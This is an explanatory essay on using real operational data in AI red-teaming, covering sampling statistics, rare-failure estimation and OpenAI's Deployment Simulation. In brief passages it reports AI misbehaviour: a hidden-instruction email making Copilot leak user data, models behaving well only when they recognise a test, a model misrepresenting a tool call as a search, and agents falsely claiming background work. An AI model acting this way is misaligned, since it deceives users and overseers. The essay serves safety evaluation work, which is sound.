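# Using real operational data in red-teaming AI systems: preparedness and the risk of a narrower test distribution

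## What operational data is and why testers disagree about using it

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. The practice later spread to the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations and then to computer security, where the US National Security Agency began using it in the 1980s.

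People use the term more loosely in AI. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and with the developers' help. A longer US government definition, in NTIA's *glossary of terms*, adds that dedicated teams usually do the work with adversarial methods, and it counts "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" among the flaws. In *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, the Georgetown research centre CSET complains that people now apply the term to AI testing in general, though red-teaming is only one phase of it.

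Testers of a chatbot or an agent (a program that uses a language model to act through tools such as a browser or a database) need situations to put it in. They can invent these situations or take them from operational data, which is the record of an AI system in real use: conversations, agent runs, incident reports and observed attacks. Which source is better depends a good deal on what the test is for.

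### Two aims

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, distinguishes two goals that developers pursue together before releasing a model. One is to see how the model responds under stress, in situations that are very unlikely to arise in ordinary traffic. The other is to learn which misbehaviours will occur in deployment, and how often.

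The first job is a search, so a tester who gets a model to explain how to make a poison has succeeded, however odd the prompt. The second is a survey, which requires prompts in roughly the proportions in which users send them.

Testers go wrong when they treat the results of a search for failures as a measure of how often failures occur. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that red-teaming traditionally gave qualitative information about weak points. Testers now increasingly report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden result. The paper treats this rate as an estimate of a quantity that is defined only once the tester has specified a distribution of attack goals, a criterion of success and the conditions of the attack. A 40% success rate on a hundred hand-picked prompts is very weak evidence of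 what share of customers will receive a harmful reply. A team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that bugs often escape red teams, particularly teams with little access or few resources.

### Four kinds of record

The simplest kind of operational data is a record of an ordinary conversation, with the messages from both sides in order. WildChat, a public collection, holds exchanges from 2023 and 2024 between ChatGPT and people who got free access and agreed to the release of their anonymised transcripts. OpenAI's private records are more recent and far more numerous, but for their main study Williams and colleagues used only traffic from users who allow such use, and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with file attachments. No conversation log, public or private, records what the user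 did after the conversation, such as whether they took the wrong dose of a medicine on the chatbot's advice.

A record of an agent run also includes each tool call and the tool's reply, often the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), and sometimes a copy of the files it worked on. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an agent with remote access to its user's machine that made unintended changes to the system and left the computer unusable. The log of a run like that can show, command by command, where things went wrong. However, logs do not record effects beyond the tools, such as the state of a bank account the morning after a payment service replied. They also do not show what an agent would have done with a tool it did not have.

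Incident reports start with the harm. The OECD's definition, which Ezell and colleagues adopt, covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded public reports of harm to children. In one case, a weapons detector at a Baltimore-area high school flagged a student's bag of chips as a firearm, and armed police handcuffed the student.

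A report of this sort describes the outcome, the people and the institution, but usually lacks the technical record. Ezell and colleagues observe that public databases depend on voluntary disclosure and so rarely include anything as sensitive as a chain of thought. Many harms never reach a database. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that databases compiled from news capture a fraction of the total and favour acute, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse ones. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) gathers posts on X about AI systems that covertly work against their users' intentions. It notes that some people stay silent, including professional developers bound by confidentiality and users who do not recognise that what they saw was remarkable.

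Records of attacks come from defenders. Computer-security teams use system logs and intelligence shared between organisations to profile attackers' goals, resources and habitual techniques. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI red teams do the same. Attacks devised by red-teamers count as invented tests. For example, Ezell and colleagues recount a case in which red-teamers devised an email with hidden instructions that made Microsoft's Copilot assistant give up sensitive information about its user. If a criminal had sent the same email, and a defender had kept it with a record of the assistant's actions, that file would be operational data. No such file exists for attacks that went unnoticed or that nobody has thought of yet.

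### What changes when the agent can pay

Suppose a shop runs an agent that looks up orders and answers questions about them. Nine in ten conversations concern deliveries, and there the agent misbehaves once in a thousand. The rest are complaints, where it misbehaves once in a hundred. If *w* is the share of each kind of situation and *p* the chance of misbehaviour in it, the overall rate is

*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019,

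or about two conversations in a thousand. The range of situations that a set of tests covers, with the weight each receives, is the *test distribution*. Tests that copy the shop's logs inherit the logs' weights.

Now the shop lets the agent issue refunds. As customers hear about this, complaints rise to four in ten conversations. The rate becomes 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.0046, more than double what it was, although the agent behaves exactly as before in each kind of conversation. The increase comes from *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the test data and those in which the system is later used.

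Situations missing from the old records are a more serious problem than changed weights. Some people will now invent lost parcels to collect money, which hardly anyone had a reason to do last year. This situation has a weight of zero in the records, so the estimate stays the same however badly the agent handles it. There may also be a message that makes the agent refund every order in the system. This is a *tail risk*, a failure so severe and rare that an ordinary sample of use is unlikely to contain it.

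### The case for records and the case against

Testers who favour operational records can argue first that the records are relevant to how the system will be used. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of practitioners, reports that they often write scenarios without considering where the system will be used, and choose collections of prompts for their size or availability. In-house teams also tend to look for harms that developers have already named, a criticism that *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) makes in arguing for public red-teaming. Real users don't limit themselves to what testers or developers have listed, and the shop's logs will include customers who paste in a whole quarrel with the courier or switch languages halfway through a sentence.

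Operational data can also make tests more realistic. Models can often recognise that they are being tested, which testers call evaluation awareness, and a model that behaves well only when tested will seem safer than it is. Exam-style wording can be enough for a model to recognise a test. A recorded conversation has few such clues, because nobody wrote it as a test. Testers can check a test's realism by showing a judge a real transcript beside a test transcript and asking which is more realistic. The realism win rate is how often the judge picks the test transcript, and at 50% the judge cannot tell the two apart.

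I think the best argument for using operational data is that it produces predictions that can be proved wrong. In a method called replay, a developer takes the opening part of a recorded conversation (the prefix), has an unreleased model continue it, and examines the reply. OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation. The developer states how often it expects each misbehaviour, releases the model, and repeats the measurement on real traffic. OpenAI also keeps a set of "challenging prompts" that made an earlier model misbehave. Results on that set cannot be checked against real traffic as directly, because no user population will ever send that selection in those proportions.

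Much of the case against using operational data comes from people who use it. Williams and colleagues list what can make future traffic differ from past traffic, including new applications, world events, new tools, changes in privacy rules, and the season. They also say that their results are not evidence of robustness to a step-change in model capabilities. If a new capability creates a danger that no old prompt would elicit, a larger sample of old prompts will not reveal it.

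The people who use a system also change. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population testers had in mind and the population the system reaches, and places the overlooked harms mostly in non-English languages and non-Western settings. The paper is concerned with the threat model, the tester's account of who might do what to the system, but logs can have the same gap. For example, when a product enters a new country, it has no records of the people there.

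Attackers are an even bigger problem because they change their methods on purpose. A static attack, which is fixed in advance, tests whether a defence stops methods that have already been used. An adaptive attack, which the attacker adjusts to the defence, may look little like anything in past records. Being able to check a forecast is also much less useful when the failure is severe, because the check comes after release. Finding out then that a forecast was wrong is embarrassing if it was about rude replies, but far more serious if every customer's address has leaked.

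Both camps could accept the condition in Kaur's (2026) *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that test inputs must represent the deployment the tester draws conclusions about. They disagree about how to meet it, because only past deployment has been observed but the next one is what matters. Separating the two aims resolves some of the disagreement, since a survey needs realistic proportions and a search for disasters does not. Some remains because the refund tool disrupts the shop's survey as well as its search.

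### Narrow inputs and narrow outputs

A test can be "confined to the past" in its inputs, if it puts the system in only a few kinds of situation, or in its outputs, if it can detect only a few kinds of failure. Old records restrict the inputs but don't necessarily restrict the outputs, because a new model writes the replies.

One message in the shop's old logs reads, "My parcel never came and I want my money back." The old agent apologised and gave the customer a telephone number. Given the same message, the new agent may issue a refund without looking up the order, so a year-old prompt can reveal a new failure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) illustrates this with "calculator hacking", a misbehaviour that appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. According to the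 post, realistic contexts can bring out behaviour that was absent from the traffic they came from.

Two conditions apply. Someone has to look for unexpected failures, because a grader with a fixed list of known misbehaviours will miss a new one, whether the prompts are real or invented. The test environment must also allow the failure to happen. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated tests of customer-service agents at the digital bank Nubank, in which tools that would change something return made-up replies. This keeps real accounts safe but leaves side effects untested. With such a test, the shop could catch its agent ordering a refund it should have refused, but could not find out whether the payment system would then pay twice.

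Old prompts cover only the situations that were logged. If last year's logs don't include a fraudster who files forty claims in a night, a tester who wants to test that case has to invent it.

### Invented tests can be narrow too

Two critiques from 2025 cast doubt on the idea that invented tests are broader than tests drawn from operational records. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming began as a way of challenging an organisation's assumptions but has narrowed, in AI, to looking for flaws in models. They want red teams to start when a system is first proposed, by asking whether AI is needed at all, and to continue until the system is retired. The teams would also study how the model, its users and the surrounding software affect one another.

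Sinha and colleagues make a similar complaint from the perspective of computer security, based on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on red-teaming in computer security. Every AI paper reported an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning the wider system or analysing its vulnerabilities. None of the security papers reported exploiting an AI component. Real attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is an AI component. Sinha and colleagues also relay a criticism that researchers studying jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules) seldom consider whether the same material can be found through a web search.

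Their remedy is to base attacker profiles on current intelligence and system logs, while expressly leaving room for speculative threats. Some object to borrowing from computer security, arguing that AI differs in kind from other software and that security habits would impose the wrong structure on a field still changing fast. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers don't distinguish between AI and other software. Majumdar and colleagues also want to borrow from computer security, but concede that its lessons may not carry over to systems whose behaviour is probabilistic.

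In the bag-of-chips case, a tester with a folder of photographs could have found that the detector sometimes mistakes a snack for a gun, but would have recorded it as just another false alarm. Jiao and colleagues call the model's error ordinary and attribute the incident's severity to the surrounding procedure, which sent armed police before a person had confirmed the detection. Testing the model alone could not have revealed this problem, because the procedure was not part of the model.

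Real records do not solve this problem by themselves. Another case in the same collection concerns a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. Jiao and colleagues observe that no single message in such an exchange has to cross a safety threshold. Testers who score invented prompts one reply at a time would miss that harm, and testers who regenerate one reply from a real conversation, as OpenAI currently does, could miss it too.

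## What a sample of past use can and cannot reveal

The sum that gave the shop's misbehaviour rate works for any system, however many situations it meets. With *w*ₛ again for the share of use that falls in situation *s*, and *p*ₛ for the chance of failure there,

future failure rate = Σ *w*ₛ*p*ₛ,

added up over every situation. Replaying old conversations through a new model brings *p*ₛ up to date but leaves the weights as they were. The tester ends up calculating Σ *w*ₛ(old) *p*ₛ, which differs from the true rate by

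Σ [*w*ₛ(new) − *w*ₛ(old)] *p*ₛ.

This error is small if use hardly changes, or if the system fails about equally often everywhere. It is large when use shifts towards situations that the system handles badly, and attackers cause such shifts on purpose. Suppose one odd prompt always breaks a model, and one conversation in ten million contains it. If someone posts the prompt on a forum and one conversation in ten thousand then contains it, the failure becomes a thousand times as common, though the model has not changed. Wu and Hilton (2024) argue in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that failures too rare to turn up in training are worth studying partly because distribution shift can make them much more likely, especially if an adversary chooses the inputs.

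Testers also face sampling error because they examine only some of the records. More data reduces this error but does not correct outdated weights.

### Two invented examples

Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, and a tester replays 1 million conversations. (Williams and colleagues use the same figures to illustrate a limit of their method.) The chance that none of them fails is (1 − 10⁻⁷)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so the tester has a 9.5% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A 95% chance would require about 30 million conversations. If the product handles 50 million a day, its users will encounter the failure about five times a day.

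More data would solve that problem, at a price. In the next example it would not. A model fails once in 100,000 conversations in all its existing uses. The developer then adds a tool, which creates a kind of situation that no old record contains. This situation will make up 1% of future use, and the model fails in it once in 1,000 times. The future rate is

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0000199,

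or about 2 in 100,000. The old records give 1 in 100,000, half the true rate.

A sample of 1 million old conversations would contain about 10 failures, give or take about 6, so the tester would know the estimate was rough. A sample of 100 million would contain about 1,000 failures, give or take 60. The tester would then put the rate between 0.94 and 1.06 in 100,000 with far more confidence, but the estimate would still be wrong by half.

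### What a clean result rules out

A tester who finds no failures at all has still learned something. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, a clean result would require more luck than the tester is willing to assume. So

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

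When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The tester can put the rate below 1% after 300 clean trials, and below 3 in a million after 1 million clean trials.

In the catastrophic example, the true rate is one-thirtieth of that last bound. The bound is correct but not very reassuring, since a rate of 3 in a million would mean 150 catastrophes a day for a product with 50 million daily conversations. A clean sample also cannot separate one very low rate from another. Wu and Hilton point out that when a probability is far below 1/*n*, the sample will almost always contain no cases, whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

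The derivation assumes that the trials are independent and come from the kind of use the bound is meant to cover. A thousand near-identical messages from one customer's script provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials. In the example of the new tool, a bound from old conversations applies only to old uses.

### OpenAI's detection threshold

Williams and colleagues extended this reasoning to types of failure that nobody had listed in advance. Before looking at production traffic from GPT-5.4, they registered a prediction that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in it above a certain rate. They defined that rate as the lowest at which

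chance of fewer than *m* occurrences in *N* samples ≤ α/*M*.

Here *N* is the number of sampled replies, about 700,000, from between 7 and 21 days after release. A new type has to occur at least *m* = 10 times in the sample to count as detectable. *M* = 10 is the assumed maximum number of new types, and α = 5% is the accepted chance of missing at least one of them through bad luck in the draw.

Splitting the 5% budget equally among ten types gives each 0.5%. A type that occurs an average of 20 times per sample of 700,000 will occur fewer than ten times in about 0.5% of samples, so the threshold is 20 in 700,000, or about 2.9 in 100,000.

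If the aim is to find only one type, and a single occurrence is enough, the same formula reduces to the rule of three and gives a threshold of 3 in 700,000, or 0.43 in 100,000. OpenAI's threshold is almost seven times as high. Most of the difference comes from requiring ten occurrences, which on its own would raise the threshold to 2.2 in 100,000. This requirement seems sensible because an auditor might dismiss one odd reply as noise but is more likely to notice a pattern in ten.

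The audit found no new type, which is consistent with the prediction. But the guarantee assumes, as Williams and colleagues state, that the audit has perfect recall, meaning that it misses nothing that occurs ten times or more. If the audit recognised only half the occurrences and needed ten recognised cases, the threshold would double to 5.7 in 100,000. No sample size would help if the audit could not recognise a type at all, which could happen with deception, since Williams and colleagues say that detecting it often depends on the model revealing its intent in its reasoning. Their only evidence on recall is the calculator hacking described earlier, which their audit would have caught before release. They call this evidence limited because that behaviour was relatively common.

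Even with perfect recall, a product that sends 10 million replies a day could produce 280 failures of one new type every day and stay below the threshold. The threshold also doesn't depend on severity, so a leaked database counts the same as a false claim to have searched the web. OpenAI took this sample after release, so its weights matched real use at the time. A tester who applied the formula to old conversations before release would get the same threshold, but it would hold only for the old mix of situations.

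### The chance that the next failure is a new one

Another way to think about unknown failures is to ask how many of the known ones have occurred only once. If an audit keeps finding types that it never sees again, there are probably more to come. If every type has turned up dozens of times, the list is probably close to complete. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, makes this precise:

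chance that the next failure is of an unseen type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (total number of failures seen).

We can see why by removing each recorded failure in turn and checking whether its type still appears among the rest. The type disappears only if that failure was its sole example. The share of failures whose type disappears is therefore exactly the ratio above, and it estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new type.

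Suppose an audit of 20 million conversations finds 200 failures of 15 types, four of which occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of an unseen type is 4/200, or 2%. Since the model fails once in 100,000 conversations, an unseen type of failure should occur about once in 5 million. This figure is the combined probability of all unseen types, so it does not show how many there are or how bad they might be. It also depends on how finely the auditors divide failures into types. If they treat every variant as a separate type, more types will have a single example and the estimate will be higher.

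The argument works only if the next failure comes from the same source as the recorded ones. If the tool from the earlier example is added, about half of all future failures will involve it. If the logs could not have contained that type of failure, the chance that the next failure is of an unseen type is about 50%, but the estimate from the logs is still 2%.

### Oversampling and reweighting

Testers can find rare failures with less effort if they have some idea where to look. In stratified sampling, they divide the records into groups, draw extra cases from the risky groups, and then adjust their estimates for the oversampling.

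Suppose 1% of the shop's conversations are disputes about money. The agent fails in one dispute in 1,000 and in one other conversation in a million, which makes the true rate about 1.1 in 100,000. The shop can afford to replay 20,000 conversations. If it draws them at random it will get about 200 disputes, and four times in five it will see no failure at all. If instead it draws 10,000 disputes and 10,000 other conversations, it should see about ten failures. The raw rate of 10 in 20,000 would exaggerate the problem about 45 times over, so the shop multiplies each group's rate by that group's real share of use:

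0.01 × (10/10,000) + 0.99 × (0/10,000) = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000, which is close to the truth.

This leaves the shop with less evidence about everything else. It has only 10,000 trials outside the disputes, all without failures, so by the rule of three the failure rate there could be as high as 3 in 10,000, thirty times the overall estimate. Stratified sampling works well if the tester has guessed correctly where the failures are, but can mislead otherwise. Williams and colleagues propose it for future versions of their method, as a way to find catastrophes that occur once in 10 million conversations.

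Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual inputs. The tester draws inputs from a distribution *Q* that makes failures more common than they are under *P*, the distribution of interest. Each failure on an input *x* counts as *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), and each success counts as zero. For example, if an input is 100 times as likely under *Q* as under *P*, a failure on it counts as one-hundredth. The average over all the draws is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate under *P*.

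Wu and Hilton tested this on three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. They used artificial inputs, such as strings of random English words, and counted it as a failure when the model chose a particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. They ran more than 4 billion inputs for each model and type of input to learn the true probabilities, and picked tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for such rare outputs to turn up in ordinary sampling. Importance sampling, which used the model's gradients to find inputs that made the token more likely, gave the best estimates. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations were less accurate, but still better than ordinary sampling.

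Wu and Hilton also observe that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if the tester can calculate the ratio *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). In principle, testers could then use a search for failures to estimate how often those failures occur. In practice, nobody can calculate *Q*(*x*), the probability that a human red-teamer would think of a given prompt, or *P*(*x*), the probability that a customer would send it.

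Importance sampling also fails if the search never finds an input that triggers the failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that this often happens for the rarest events, and the method then returns an estimate of zero. Using the same kind of small models, they compared two alternatives that use internal activations. One was more accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. The other tended to overestimate, but could score better when they penalised underestimates heavily. They conclude that an audit for catastrophic risks may reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

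### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a failure can be rare even when the dangerous prompt is common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, with no jailbreaks added. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

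Generating ten thousand answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the model's answers. They first build an unsafe version of the model using activation steering. They compute the average difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add it to the activations while the model writes. A strongly steered model may produce harmful answers that the original would never give, so they bring it closer to the original by blending the two models' predictions or by switching to the original after the first few tokens. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the best settings. Then they sample answers from the unsafe model and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe model. If the unsafe model gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten and the original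 gives it one time in 100,000, each appearance counts for one ten-thousandth.

The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination on small sets of ordinary questions, and its advantage there was greatest for the rarer behaviour.

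These checks cover only figures large enough to test by brute-force sampling. Angell and colleagues left out of the comparison the requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. Their method also produces figures too small to confirm with any practical amount of sampling, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹².

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about such cases. The researchers collected a billion short replies from a small model, 50 million for each of 20 prompts taken from WildChat, and labelled them for simple behaviours such as swearing. This gave them many genuine examples of each rare behaviour, which they compared with the samples that various methods produced. No method produced samples close to the genuine examples while using little compute. Steering and prompting stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model,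 when their samples still differed considerably from the genuine examples. Fine-tuning on genuine examples eventually did better, but it required first finding those examples by brute force. Xun and colleagues measured how closely the samples resembled real failures, not the error in a final estimate, so their results do not contradict the agreement that Angell and colleagues found. But importance sampling becomes less reliable as that resemblance weakens, and nobody can check the resemblance for the rarest failures.

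Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. The chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. One request for ways to spread xenophobic attitudes had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, while its most successful rewording had a 19% chance. A tester who sorts conversations into situations would naturally group both wordings under the same situation and assign them one value of *p*ₛ. An estimate from a single recorded wording could therefore be badly wrong even if the situation's weight never changed.

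The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering. They give formulas for longer conversations but did not test them.

### Working up from near misses

Other methods use the fact that some cases come closer to failure than others. One of them, splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The tester scores a batch of cases by how close they come to the failure, keeps the top tenth, generates variations that are at least as close, and keeps the top tenth of those. Six rounds reach an event with a probability of about 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

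*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used splitting to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. The method needed only the models' replies, so the study could include two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and as few as 200 evaluations gave an estimate. Splitting suits length and repetition because they come in degrees, which many dangerous behaviours do not. Xun and colleagues observe, for example, that an agent either tries to hack a website or does not.

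The prompts were also unlike anything users write. Eshra and colleagues turned random numbers into strings of tokens, using the vocabulary of a separate language model, so they could state the probability of every prompt exactly. These probabilities are the weights in the sum at the start of this section, but they do not describe anyone's use. When the researchers switched to a different vocabulary model, the estimated failure probabilities changed substantially. They warn that their figures are controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

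Extreme-value forecasting extrapolates from ordinary samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an early demonstration by a team mostly from Anthropic, starts with each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability is tiny for most queries, and much of the danger comes from the few queries where it is largest. As people send more queries, the highest elicitation probability among them is likely to rise, and Jones and colleagues found that it does so in a regular way.

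Suppose a tester has measured 1,000 queries. The top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. With ten times as many queries, the exponent moves a third of the way to zero, from −6 to −4. If the pattern holds, it will reach about −2.7 at 10,000 queries and about −1.8 at 100,000. The tester would then expect the worst of 100,000 queries to succeed about 1.7% of the time, although no query in the test had a success rate near that.

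Jones and colleagues give each query a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. They expect a straight line because extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the upper tails of many distributions take one of a few standard forms.

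The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers measured the elicitation probability of a few hundred or a thousand of them, forecast the highest probability among tens of thousands, and compared the forecast with the actual value. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their tests of the worst request, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

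In most of these tests, "failure" meant the model producing one particular sentence, because the probability of a given sentence takes little compute to calculate. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the chance of any harmful answer. If *F*(τ) is the share of queries whose chance of harm is at most τ, then the probability that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ is 1 − *F*(τ)ⁿ. They estimated *F* from 30% of their reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst cases among the remaining 70%.

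Neither test checked whether forecasts hold up when conditions change. Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same pool. Angell and colleagues split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so nearly every request must have had versions on both sides of the split. The results are good evidence that testers can forecast from a small number of queries to a larger number of the same kind, but they provide no evidence about queries of a different kind. Jones and colleagues say that they did not study distribution shift, and that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new applications for it. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk. They note that early trials with real users would help but would not capture changes over time.

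### When the records lack the dangerous situation

Stratified sampling needs at least a few records of the dangerous situation. The shop could sample disputes at fifty times the rate they occur, but it cannot sample from a category with no entries. Williams and colleagues accept that reweighting would not be enough in that case. Extreme-value forecasting has stricter requirements. Future queries must come from the same population as the tested ones, and the worst of them must continue the same trend, which a refund tool could break on its first day.

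Splitting and importance sampling over inputs need a distribution that the tester can write down, rather than operational data. This distribution may include situations that have never occurred. Wu and Hilton suggest making it wide enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive, then estimating whether the model would ever do something catastrophic. The estimate could reveal a danger that no log contains, but it would not show how often users would run into it. So far, Wu and Hilton have tried their methods only on tiny models and artificial text.

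Angell and colleagues' method depends least on past records because it accepts any prompt. A tester could invent a fraudulent refund request that no customer has tried and estimate how often the model would grant it. This supplies the missing *p*ₛ, but the tester still needs a value for *w*ₛ.

Suppose the tester invents cases for the new tool and the model fails in 1 in 1,000 of them. The overall failure rate will be 1.1 in 100,000 if the tool accounts for 0.1% of future use, and about 6 in 100,000 if it accounts for 5%. The tester can publish both figures with the assumption behind each, which is more honest than reporting the 1 in 100,000 that the old records give. After release, the developer can replace the assumed share with a measured one. Jones and colleagues suggest then tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, so that the forecast changes as use does.

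## Replaying past conversations through a new model

A developer about to replace one chatbot with another has a large stock of real prompts, in the proportions people sent them. Deployment Simulation, the version of replay that OpenAI announced in June 2026, runs such prompts through the new model to get its replies before release.

Three of the researchers behind it had described the idea in a December 2025 post on "production evaluations" for OpenAI's alignment research blog. Williams and colleagues later reused that post's categories of misaligned behaviour with small changes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied that model in April, the earlier research could predict whether a misbehaviour was about to become far more common. The June paper attempts the harder task of forecasting the rate itself.

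### From old prompts to a forecast

Suppose GPT-5.2 is the current model and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave. It starts by drawing user messages at random from GPT-5.2's traffic, giving every eligible message the same chance. It then cuts each conversation off right after the chosen message. The resulting prefix may be a single question or twenty exchanges ending with a question.

GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply, in a set-up as close to the live product as OpenAI can make it. Any earlier replies in the prefix are still GPT-5.2's, and no user responds to GPT-5.4's reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. They write the procedure as 5.4 → 5.2, with the model that replies on the left and the source of the prefixes on the right.

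The third step is an automated audit, which searches the simulated replies for kinds of misalignment that nobody has listed yet. OpenAI adds any important ones to its list of known misbehaviours. It then sets a grading procedure for each misbehaviour and counts how often it occurs. The grader is another model, GPT-5 Thinking, with written instructions for each misbehaviour. For each one, the share of simulated replies that the grader flags, *r*(5.4 → 5.2), is the forecast of *r*(5.4), the rate after release.

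After release, OpenAI applies the same graders to GPT-5.4's real replies. It checks whether any important type of misbehaviour was missing from the list, whether the known types became more or less common as predicted, and how close the forecast rates were to the real ones.

Using the same graders for the forecast and the outcome makes the comparison fair, but the comparison then can't reveal a bad grader. If a grader misses half of all lies about tool use, it will miss them in both, and the forecast will look very accurate.

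### How close the forecasts came

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after the exclusions described earlier. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of its three predecessors, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate, help with violent crime, or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine concern the model's own conduct, such as claiming to be working in the background when it is not, or asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task.

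They forecast each model's rates from its predecessor's traffic. GPT-5 had no predecessor in the data, so there were three sets of 20 forecasts. A forecast's error is the larger of the forecast and true rates divided by the smaller. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 has an error of 1.5 times if the true rate is either 15 or 6.67.

OpenAI reports that the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were roughly ten times as large. The correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

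That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are far more common than others. In GPT-5.4's real traffic, the grader found fabricated facts in about one reply in 310, but the model reasoning that it was in a test in only about one in 45,000. Any forecast that puts the common categories high and the rare ones low will correlate well with the outcome. The simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the observed GPT-5.4 rates that Williams and colleagues published, while GPT-5.2's old rates, copied forward without any simulation, have a correlation of about 0.87. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

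### The rival forecast that nothing will change

A simulation should do better than copying the old rates, which takes almost no effort. Williams and colleagues registered this as their main hypothesis for GPT-5.4, but the results did not support it. The simulation had lower error in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error was slightly higher.

They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If *p* is the forecast rate and *q* the observed one, the score is

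−[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)],

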